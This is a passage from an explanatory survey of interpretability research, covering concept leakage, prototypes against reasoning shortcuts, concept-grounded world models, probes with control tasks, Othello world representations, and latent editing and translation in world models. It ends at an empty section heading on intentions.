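Two papers from 2021 showed that leakage happens in practice. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a score, and found that a concept score can be accurate even when it depends on features that don't belong to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that fractional scores can give f information about other concepts or the answer. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, report that Mahinpei's group also found some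 leakage, though less, when the concepts were strictly 0 or 1. Rounding the scores would stop the leak in the photographs, but a network with several concepts can still carry extra information in the pattern of its mistakes.

Makonnen and colleagues tried to measure the leak directly. They trained one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. They used the difference in the two classifiers' remaining uncertainty to estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the scores add once the true concepts are known. They tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled the leak, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 30 levels of leakage. The estimate followed the true level in nearly all settings, but it depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which the true quantity cannot be. It is therefore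 better for comparing models than for stating how many bits a model leaks.

Debole and colleagues measured leakage in models whose concept labels come from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on images and text. Paying experts to label concepts is expensive, so an engineer may instead give one of these networks a description like "black wings" and have it label the training images. They compared the resulting models with an ordinary bottleneck model trained on human labels, using images of artificial 3D shapes (42 concepts), celebrity faces (39 concepts, with the person's recorded gender as the answer) and birds (112 concepts, 200 species).

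The leakage score starts with the concepts least related to the answer and adds the others one at a time. At each step, one classifier predicts the answer from the model's concepts and another predicts it from the true concepts. The score is the average advantage of the model's concepts over the true ones, rescaled so that 0 means no advantage and 1 is the maximum. The table also gives F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of real cases the model finds (1 is perfect). AUC, also in the table, is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it.

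| Images | Source of concept labels | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | people | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
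| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

CLIP and Grounding DINO are foundation models that link images to text. On face images, using either one to supply concept labels led to better answers than using human labels, but much worse concepts. Choosing a model by its answers alone would therefore have favored the least trustworthy explanations. Leakage also occurred with human labels. Several of the AUC figures are below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so they are safer to use as a ranking than as absolute values.

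The bird results show that a model can have bad concepts without leakage. With CLIP's labels, the concepts were poor (0.25), yet the answers were almost as good as with human labels and the leakage score was 0.01. The model's concepts carried useful information under the wrong names. They had no advantage over the 112 true concepts, because those are already very informative about the species. A leakage test would also fail to detect the swap of "pedestrian" and "red light" in the last section, since two swapped labels together contain exactly as much information as two correct ones.

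The results depended heavily on how well the foundation model could handle the subject of the images. Grounding DINO's bird labels had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, and its bird concepts were by far the best in the table apart from those with human labels. No foundation model did well on the artificial shapes, perhaps because such images are unlike their training data. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might label better but would need more computing power.

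### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage, as most researchers who work on it want to do, is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, which it nearly always is outside the laboratory. Kalampalikis and colleagues give a simple example in which the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If all three are equally common, a model that recognises tops perfectly but has no other information will identify the right garment one time in three. No improvement in the concept will help, because the missing information is only in the image.

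An engineer can accept the poor accuracy, find more concepts, or let through information beyond the named concepts. Finding more concepts costs money, and it is hard to know which ones a future task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that models with automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so these lists are incomplete too. He assumes that few people would accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, which leaves the option of letting extra information through.

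He divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction overwrites and a residual R that it leaves unchanged. He calls leakage benign if R contains whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts (sufficiency) and the overwritten part contains the information about the concept itself (localisation).

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss: the error on the answer when all concepts have their true values. If corrections leave R untouched and f is flexible enough, the lowest value that f can reach is

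```
H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)
```

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the true concepts. For the three garments it is 1.58 bits. Training can't change it, so the loss can fall only if R supplies more of the missing information. The formula covers only sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga has no practical way to enforce localisation directly. It appears anyway, and he hypothesises that this is because networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions.

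He tested the idea on the bird images with only 22 concepts, using two models. The leaky model had 500 unnamed activations next to the concepts and used the extra loss term. The strict model was an independently trained bottleneck model with almost no leakage. The leaky model identified the species correctly in 73.3% of images and the strict one in 47.6%, while their concepts were about equally accurate (AUC of 0.937 and 0.939). Corrections raised the leaky model's accuracy, and after several of them it did better than the strict model did with all 22 concepts corrected. A leaky model can therefore still be correctable, but without the extra loss term, several kinds of leaky model gained nothing from corrections on this task.

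Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the leaky and strict models, nearly as many as for two strict models from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts in much the same way as the strict one. It is weaker evidence about the explanation as a whole, because 500 small weights can have a larger combined effect than five large ones. The leaky model's advantage of almost 26 points presumably comes from the unnamed activations, so for the birds that make up that advantage, a list of concepts leaves out what decided the answer.

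Espinosa Zarlenga partly concedes this. He calls such explanations partial, and he doesn't dispute that leaked information can include misleading correlations or that leakage can make corrections fail on unfamiliar data. But he claims that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck. If f receives only the concepts, their values account for every answer it gives, including the wrong ones.

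His two conditions also rule out the photograph example, where the same number encodes both the shirt and the age, so correcting "young" erases the information about the shirt. The defence works best for designs that keep the extra information in separate slots. In these designs, "young" can mean only that the person is young, and a user can see that something else also affects the answer. Kalampalikis and colleagues build on this idea by adding a side-channel, discouraging the model from relying on it during training, and measuring how much the answer depends on it. They also have the engineer draw a graph of which concepts may affect which answers, and remove all other connections. "T-shirt" can then depend on "tops" but not on an unrelated concept. This requires someone to know the right graph.

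### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

Leakage adds information to a concept, while a reasoning shortcut gives the concept another meaning. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to prevent shortcuts with prototypes. A person labels a few images for each concept, and a network turns each image into a point z. The prototype of a concept is the average of its labelled points. The network then classifies a new image by its distance to the prototypes:

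```
p(concept c | image) = exp(−‖z − prototype of c‖²) / sum of the same term over all concepts
```

If the squared distance is 1 to "4" and 3 to "3", and these are the only concepts, the probability of "4" is 0.88. In ordinary training with a rule, the model can learn to classify an unlabelled 4 as any digit that gives the right sum. With prototypes, how training moves the 4's point also depends on how close that point is to the labelled digits.

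Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per concept in two artificial tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network receives pairs of handwritten digits and their sum. In Kand-Logic, it must recognise patterns of coloured shapes. Adding prototypes to DeepProbLog, an established system that combines networks with logical rules, raised the concept F1 from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic.

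Part of the gain comes from having labels. An ordinary network pretrained on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies reached an F1 of 55% on the digits and 91% on the shapes. Prototypes therefore made a large difference for the handwritten digits, which vary a lot, and almost none for the shapes, which look much alike.

Other remedies did poorly on the digits when used alone. With DeepProbLog, making the network reconstruct the image gave an F1 of 7%. Encouraging it to spread its predictions over the digits gave 1%, as did labelling every 4 and 9 in the data set. Combining these last two remedies gave 96%, which matched prototypes but used far more labels. With another rule-based method, the same combination reached only 31%, while prototypes reached 98%.

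A network that uses prototypes needs a separate extractor for each group of concepts, such as shape and colour, and images of the same concept have to end up close together. Every concept should also have a labelled example. On Kand-Logic, F1 fell from 94% to 65% with one concept unlabelled and to 42% with two.

Real street scenes were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 frames from a driving data set with 21 concepts each, a total of 2,646 yes-or-no judgements. F1 rose from 8% to 16%, with a spread between runs of about 15 points. The network merged far fewer concepts than before, but with F1 this low, its labels are too unreliable to explain why a vehicle stopped.

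### World models with named states

The models described so far give one answer per image or pair of images. A world model also has to predict what happens next, which provides an extra training signal because a wrong concept will usually lead to a wrong prediction later. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, October 2026) uses this signal to learn concepts without labelling any of them individually.

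The concept-grounded world model was tested in two small games. In Ice Slider, an agent slides over an 8 × 8 grid until a rock or the edge stops it. In Two Rooms, the agent has to press a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal on a 9 × 15 grid. An encoder processes each cell of the image separately and scores each concept in that cell, such as "agent", "wall" or "lava". Two Rooms has 135 cells and six concepts, so its state is a list of 810 named numbers.

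The part that predicts the next state learns nothing. It applies rules that the researchers wrote in temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds now, next, always or eventually:

```
always:   exactly one cell contains the agent
next:     agent at (1,2), action "right", no wall at (1,3)  →  agent at (1,3)
label:    the agent eventually reaches the goal  (yes or no for the whole game)
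```

Only the last kind of statement has labels. In Two Rooms, each recorded game, or trajectory, has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. Fifty trajectories therefore have 150 labels.

Training adjusts the encoder until its scores match these labels, satisfy the rules in every frame and match the rules' predictions for the next frame. Because the scores are fractions, the logic has to be fuzzy, and Andreoni and colleagues compare two versions. In product logic, "A and B" has the value A × B, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and a small change to either score changes the result. In Gödel logic, "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, 0.8, and a small change to the 0.9 does not affect the result, so most scores get no signal about how to improve.

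Andreoni and colleagues found that two further measures were necessary. One rule states that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the next cell must be a wall. The encoder can satisfy this rule by recognising the wall, but also by reporting no agent anywhere, so the first measure stops the rule from changing the scores for "agent". The second keeps all scores away from 0 and 1 early in training, so that the encoder doesn't settle on an interpretation too soon.

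They trained every model with ten random seeds on 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 trajectories. This table shows the average concept F1 in Two Rooms with 3,200 trajectories, for states read from an image and for states that the model predicted 40 steps ahead:

| Model | From the image | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, product logic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores free to settle early | 0.63 | 0.51 |
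| Rules free to change "agent" | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gödel logic | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, read by a probe | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The full method also scored 1.00 with 200 trajectories and 0.98 with 50. Gödel logic never grounded the concepts in either game, regardless of the amount of data. NeSy-MM, an earlier rule-based model, was given the same rules and labels and still got some concepts wrong. Correct knowledge about the world was therefore not enough, and success depended on details of the training method. At least some of the failures would be visible without concept labels. In Ice Slider with 3,200 trajectories, seven of the ten runs in which scores could settle early satisfied the rules, and all seven had perfect concepts.

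LeWorldModel, a purely neural model from the JEPA family, has no named concepts, so Andreoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on its latent representation, with the true concepts as labels. The probe identified concepts from a single image as well as the concept-grounded model did. The encoding claim holds for both models, so a test on single frames would give no reason to prefer the built-in concept layer.

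The difference appears in long predictions. The 0.95 in the table is an average that includes walls and other things that never move. For the agent and the door, F1 fell to 0.86 after 40 steps, and to 0.57 for a model trained on 50 trajectories. Some of this drop may come from errors in the probe, which was trained only on states that came from images, and the predicted states may look different. But the model also planned badly, which suggests that its predictions were wrong too.

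To plan, the concept-grounded model encodes the first image and then searches for actions that make "the agent eventually reaches the goal" true according to the rules. Gödel logic with added noise worked best for this search, although it was useless for learning the concepts. With it, the model solved every test in the version of Two Rooms without lava and 96.3% in the full version. LeWorldModel solved 37.8% of the tests without lava, even though it got a new image every five actions. In Ice Slider, the concept-grounded model solved 100% of the tests and LeWorldModel solved 69.1%. When each plan could be no longer than the shortest solution, the concept-grounded model still solved 100%, while LeWorldModel solved 3.6%.

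In another test, the door opened and closed at every step. The concept-grounded model solved 94.9% of these games without retraining, and LeWorldModel solved 7.2%. The comparison is uneven because Andreoni and colleagues gave their model new rules for the door, while LeWorldModel received no information about the change. The result does show a practical advantage of named states, since an engineer can change a rule about doors only if the model has something called "door" for the rule to refer to.

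These results depend on complete and correct rules, in small worlds where nothing happens by chance and every concept is visible in a single image. The long-range predictions are exact because correct rules applied to a correct first state make every later state correct. Nobody can write such rules for a street, because rules can specify that a pedestrian doesn't walk through a wall but can't determine whether she will cross. Andreoni and colleagues suggest learning the missing rules from data or adding a learned component for what the rules don't cover, and they acknowledge that weaker knowledge could bring reasoning shortcuts back.

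## Experiments that read objects and events from trained models

The concept-grounded world model can output a label for a door because Andreoni and colleagues gave it a slot for doors. Most trained models have no such slots, so engineers have to read labels out of z after training, usually with a probe.

### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe for "pedestrian", the engineer freezes the vehicle's model, runs it on video in which people have marked the pedestrians, and saves each z with a label for whether a pedestrian was marked. A fitting procedure then finds the weights and cut-off that best separate the z values labeled "pedestrian" from the rest.

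The test scenes should come from different drives from the training scenes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the probe could recognise ones it saw in training. For this reason, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* puts each complete episode in either the training set or the test set.

This procedure does not use the model's predictions, so a good score supports only the encoding claim, as in Liao and Cao's pendulum experiment.

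Even the claim that a model encodes a concept needs care, because the probe learns too. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure the probe's own contribution.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the method for a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Such a probe might learn that the activations for "walk" go with "verb", without using any information about the word's role in its sentence. For the control task, a researcher gives every distinct word a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adjective wherever it occurs, and trains another probe on these tags. The difference between the two scores is the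 selectivity:

```
selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels
```

For the vehicle, the engineer could randomly assign each street a yes or no and give that label to all its frames. Suppose the pedestrian probe is right 95% of the time. If a probe trained on the random labels reaches 93%, the pedestrian probe may only have learned which streets are busy. If the random-label probe reaches only 55%, the 95% is much better evidence that the model represents pedestrians. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise says that when selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

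*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a good objection to control tasks, which rely on the assumption that activations can't contain a random label. Its probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points less than for the real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe contributed little of its own. The random tag depends only on the word, and activations may well encode which word they belong to. Similarly, z probably contains a good deal of information about the street. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to run another test, but it doesn't prove that the encoding claim is false.

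A control can also test for one specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run, called patching, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

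### Othello: from "black" to "mine"

Testing the use claim requires a specific edit to z. If the edit removes a pedestrian, the forecast should no longer show her walking, but the parked cars should stay where they are. Random edits of the same size are a useful comparison, since almost any large disturbance changes the output.

The best-known example is a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The training data contained only the names of squares in the order of play, with no rules, no picture of a board and no indication that discs have colours.

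After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that excluded all games starting with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error on the random network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

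To test whether the network used the board state that the probe read, the researchers adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They repeated this in each of the following layers, because information from before the edit would otherwise partly undo it. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

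Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. Their best results for each kind of probe were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
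| Two layers | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Write side = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", turn = +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and colour = +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

```
colour = side × turn
```

A linear probe can only add up its inputs, so it can't compute this product. If it recognises every empty square (about 53% of the total) and guesses the colour of the rest, it scores 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 77%, close to the 75% in the table. A probe with two layers can do the multiplication and so convert the network's categories into the labels that Li and colleagues chose. The complicated form they found was therefore largely a result of those labels.

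The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer:

```
x_new = x + α · direction
```

They tested this on 1,000 positions. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Errors after changing a disc's colour | Errors after removing a disc |
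|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Small steps, using the black/white probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Both sets of names, "black/white" and "mine/yours", pass this test, because at any single move turning a black disc white is the same as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The intervention therefore shows that the network uses the information, but not which names fit it. To decide between them, one has to apply the same direction on both players' turns. A "black" direction would always make the disc black, while a "mine" direction would make it black when Black is to move and white when White is. Nanda and colleagues' directions behave like "mine" directions.

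The vehicle could have the same problem. A probe for "car in the northbound lane" might be accurate even though the model represents "oncoming car". An engineer who pushed z along the "northbound" direction would then get a car in the southbound lane whenever the vehicle was heading north.

The labels "mine" and "yours" also leave some of the network's behavior unexplained. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. But edits to its internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network may well use both the board and the simpler rules.

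Later work has mostly extended these findings. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models learned very similar board features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one network, though the similarity is evidence only that the models encode the board, not that they use it. Zhang (2026), as cited in Liu and Chen's *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), found roughly linear game states in two world models trained by reinforcement learning and changed the models' predictions by shifting those states.

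### Symbols without names in V-JEPA 2

Othello has a known board, so researchers could try different names for its squares. Ordinary video has no ready-made list of things to name, so Liu used a codebook to find the categories in V-JEPA 2 and left naming them for later.

He ran 48 short videos of five actions through the frozen encoder, which produces 1,568 lists of numbers per video, one for each small patch of the image over two frames. A trained layer compressed these lists, and an eight-entry codebook turned each into a symbol. The most common symbol in a video represented the whole video.

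Liu wanted to know whether the symbols reflect physical variables such as the angle of a grip. His videos had labels only for actions, so he used pairs of actions as stand-ins:

| Pair of actions | Stands in for | Videos with symbol 5 | Reported information | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archery / bowling | grasp angle | 100% / 90% | 0.036 bits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| kite flying / high jump | object geometry | 90% / 100% | 0.036 bits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
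| marching / archery | motion over time | 70% / 100% | 0.117 bits | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

Liu summarises the p-values as p < 10⁻⁴ and compares the information with a maximum of 3 bits, the capacity of eight symbols. The maximum here is 1 bit, because the choice is between two equally common actions. The reported values also seem to use natural logarithms. The percentages in the table give 0.052 bits for the first two pairs and 0.169 bits for the last, which is still a weak relationship.

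The p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Liu acknowledges that his tests treat many observations from the same video as independent, although there were only nine or ten videos per action. With ten videos per action, the result for grasp angle comes from a single bowling video with a different symbol. That video had to fall in one group or the other, so it is no evidence of a difference. For marching, three videos out of twenty had a different symbol, and all three would fall in the same group by chance about one time in five.

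Liu also claims that any symbolic structure is attributable entirely to V-JEPA 2, because the encoder is frozen and the codebook is trained without category names. This is correct as a claim about information, since the symbols are computed from z and can't differ between two videos that have the same z.

A codebook divides its data into groups even when the data vary continuously, so its symbols may not match real categories. Liu acknowledges this limitation. His results also depended on his settings. Two of the three settings he tried for training the codebook made it collapse onto very few symbols, and an earlier version that averaged the patches of each frame found no significant difference for grasp angle (p = 0.357).

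His baseline doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2's training produced the structure. He fed random noise through the pipeline, found no information, and reported that real videos gave millions of times more. That ratio is so large because he divided by a baseline of practically zero plus 10⁻⁸. A better test would be to run the real videos through an encoder with random weights, the same kind of control Li and colleagues used with Othello.

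Liu notes that the archery takes place outdoors and the bowling indoors, with different objects and background colours. His symbols could therefore differ strongly between the two without containing any information about grip.

Liu never gave the symbols meanings, which would have been premature. Symbol 5 appeared in practically every archery video but also in most videos of the other four actions, so an engineer who looked only at the archery videos might mistakenly name it "archery". Liu suggests that it stands for physical structure that all the actions share, such as gravity and the way bodies move. A codebook with too few entries would produce the same pattern, and he plans to test this with more symbols.

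### Finding where an event begins

A label such as "door opens" also needs a start and an end. A common way to find them is to monitor the model's prediction error, which should jump when something unexpected happens. In *Subspace-Decomposed JEPAs*, Thil, Read and colleagues (2026) propose looking for a change of phase instead.

Their model, SD-JEPA, reserves a small part of z for progress through a task. Training pulls this part together for frames that are close in time and pushes it apart for frames that are distant. The first two numbers give an angle θ, which works like the hand of a clock:

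```
prediction error = ‖predicted z − actual z‖
phase            = θ = the angle of the point (z1, z2)
```

When Thil and colleagues replaced the scene halfway through a task with one from another recording, θ jumped by about 1.5 radians and then stayed in a different part of the circle. Prediction error shows only when the scene changed, while θ also shows which point in the task the model's state now represents. They also reversed ten frames of a recording. The phase signal rose at both ends of the reversed stretch even though every frame was familiar, so it responds to the order of frames as well as to new scenes.

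For a test on real events, they used 40 recordings of a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube and puts it down. The events were the 160 moments when the gripper made or lost contact. The table shows the AUC for telling steps near an event from other steps, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Counts as near | Prediction error | Phase surprise |
|---|---|---|
| within 1 step | 0.238 | 0.414 |
| within 2 steps | 0.360 | 0.473 |
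| within 3 steps | 0.513 | 0.565 |

Phase does better in every row, and in 39 of the 40 recordings at the strictest setting. Thil and colleagues say the gap matters more than the absolute level. But most of these values are below 0.5, so the signals tend to be weaker near an event than elsewhere. Prediction error, for example, peaks while the arm is carrying the cube. Reversing the rule to look for low prediction error would give 0.762 in the first row, higher than any value in the table. The values above 0.5 come from a very lenient setting, where up to 28 of a recording's 37 steps count as near one of its four or so events.

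The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Thil and colleagues had an algorithm divide each recording at four points. With a tolerance of one step, boundaries based on prediction error were more accurate (F1 of 0.48) than those based on the speed at which θ changes (0.39). With a tolerance of three steps, they were slightly less accurate (0.78 against 0.81).

The simulator supplied the exact moments of contact, so these results leave open how well either signal would match boundaries that people mark.

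Naming the phases would be difficult too. Within a single recording, a linear probe on the progress part of z accounted for 91% of the variation in the cube's distance from its target. Neighbouring frames from the same recording were in both the training and test data, which probably raised this figure. Across recordings, it fell to about 3%. An angle that corresponds to "lifting the cube" in one recording may correspond to another stage in the next, so a fixed label for that angle would often be wrong.

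### Editing an imagined future

A label can describe the current state correctly even when the model predicts the next state poorly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* shows this with a simulated pole that a moving cart has to balance. The researchers used the true state as z and added noise only to the rule that predicts the next state. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the controller performed worse as the predictions got worse.

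They then tested three well-known kinds of world model, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, on simple control tasks. Each model predicted a whole sequence of latent states from the planned actions, and the researchers compared these with the states it encoded when the actions were carried out. For models that learned from images, the pole's predicted motion diverged from its real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite inaccurate predictions, so a label read from an imagined future may be wrong even when the model performs well.

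A stricter test of use is to edit z once and see whether the entire forecast changes as the label implies. If the vehicle's engineer doubles a pedestrian's walking speed in z, the model should predict that the pedestrian reaches the far kerb sooner, without further edits to z.

Liu and Chen did this with two discs that move and collide in a simulated arena. Their model keeps its state in 192 numbers. They trained it on ordinary sequences and on sequences in which one disc's velocity suddenly changes in one direction. For each such change, they computed the difference between the model's state with it and without it. Four directions were enough to approximate these differences for the purpose of editing:

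```
z_new = z + U·c
```

U contains the four directions, and c sets how far to move along each. A formula fitted to the training data computes c from the current scene and the requested change. After the edit, the model predicts 12 steps without new observations, and Liu and Chen compare the result with the simulator's output for the same change.

The edited disc has to follow its new path, and everything the change doesn't affect has to stay the same. The edit also has to outperform random edits and edits meant for another target. Velocity edits met these criteria under a rule fixed in advance, which required success in two of three newly trained models. The method also worked when Liu and Chen changed both components of a disc's velocity at once, although they had fitted the formula only to changes in one component at a time.

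Edits of position failed the specificity tests, even though position is often easier to read than velocity. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, position probes had 0–7% of the error of a control with shuffled targets, while velocity probes had 3–22%. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the label with the most accurate probe may not be the easiest to edit.

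The four directions don't have names either. Liu and Chen describe them as a place to make a change, because a change there spreads quickly through the rest of the 192 numbers. An engineer can ask for "faster to the left" even though no single number in the model represents leftward speed.

### Translating plans into sentences

In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) trained a translator that turns a sequence of imagined states into sentences, which would be less tedious than reading out a whole plan one label at a time. Their system, Somniloquy, uses DreamerV3's world model. A robot could use it to describe predicted events before acting, including how its actions would affect nearby objects.

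The training sentences come from a narrator, a program that uses hand-written rules to describe the simulator's true state. The translator learns to produce the same sentences from the latent states alone. To test it, Barker and Leonetti translate a 16-step plan, carry it out, and have the narrator describe what happened. They compare the two descriptions with BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words that two texts share.

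Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a simple 2D survival game, and somewhat lower and more variable in a realistic 3D kitchen. In a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to random places, the researchers translated 30 imagined plans from each starting point. The share of translations that mentioned each destination roughly matched the true probability of being sent there.

These scores measure whether the sentences come true, which is a detection claim about the future. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that when a sentence is wrong, they can't tell whether the world model made a bad prediction or the translator misdescribed a good one. A sentence can also come true without describing what the model imagined. If chopping a tree in the game nearly always yields wood, the translator may learn to add "collect wood" whether or not the imagined states contain any. Researchers could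 test for this with an edit like Liu and Chen's, removing the wood from the imagined states and checking whether it disappears from the sentence.

By default, the translator's training errors also adjust the world model, making its latent states easier to put into words. The model may then encode a fact only because the narrator mentions it. Barker and Leonetti found similar translation quality when these errors didn't adjust the world model, so the adjustment isn't necessary for good sentences. In the kitchen, however, the adjustment seemed to make the agent better at its task.

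Sentences can also serve as instructions. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model without rewards, then trained new controllers inside it, rewarding them when the translation of their imagined states contained a phrase such as "go to the red key". After 100 updates, the controllers reached a 100% success rate in the real environment on all four goals tested. The environment was a small fixed grid, and the narrator's vocabulary already covered every goal. An instruction about something the narrator never mentions would have no effect, because the controller would never be rewarded for following it.

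## Experiments on labels for intentions and goal conflicts

A simulator can supply the exact moment a gripper touches a cube, but people have to infer a pedestrian's intention from what she does, and many goals lead to the same behaviour. This makes "intends to cross" and "goal conflict" harder to check than "pedestrian" or "door opens", however accurate the probe is.

### Many goals, one behaviour

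Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a goal from behaviour. Researchers write the goal as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, and look for one that makes the observed behaviour the best available. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many reward functions can meet this condition.

Suppose a woman crosses the road in front of the delivery vehicle, and a bakery and a bus stop are both on the far side.

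| What she might want | Value of crossing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 1 | 0 |
| the bus | 1 | 0 |
| nothing in particular | 0 | 0 |

Crossing is at least as good as every other option in each row, though in the last row it ties with staying. A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording because it makes every behaviour optimal. To address this, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed action clearly better than the alternatives. That rules out the last row but doesn't help to choose between bread and the bus.

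More video might. If the bakery is to the left and the bus stop to the right, and she turns left, she probably wants bread. But this assumes that she is good at getting what she wants. She could want the bus and have forgotten where it stops. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this point general by treating behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward:

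```
behaviour = planner( reward )

turns left = picks the best option   ( bakery +1, bus stop 0 )
turns left = picks the worst option  ( bakery −1, bus stop 0 )
turns left = always turns left       ( bakery  0, bus stop 0 )
```

All three pairs fit her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity doesn't single out the sensible pair, because absurd pairs like the last two can be about as simple as any pair that fits. Identifying the sensible pair requires an added assumption about how people pursue their goals.

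Access to a network's internal states helps with part of this problem. Suppose the vehicle turns left, and an engineer finds that the network has stored the location of a depot on the left. The engineer can change the stored location to one on the right and run the network again. If the vehicle now turns right, the explanation "always turns left" is wrong, even though it fitted every recorded journey. The engineer still has to work out what the stored location represents. It could be the place the vehicle is trying to reach, or just a place where the road is clear.

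Inspecting the network helps much less with the pedestrian, because the vehicle's z contains, at most, the model's prediction of what she wants. Even a perfect reading of z would reveal only that prediction, which may be wrong.

Two kinds of evidence would justify the word "intention", and a label with neither is at most a forecast of events. The first is that the label predicts what someone does in new situations, especially where rival goals lead to different actions. If the bakery is shut, a woman who wants bread may go to the supermarket, while a woman who wants the bus will carry on as before. The second is that when someone changes the labelled state, the behaviour that depends on it should change as the new intention implies.

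### Whose intention it is

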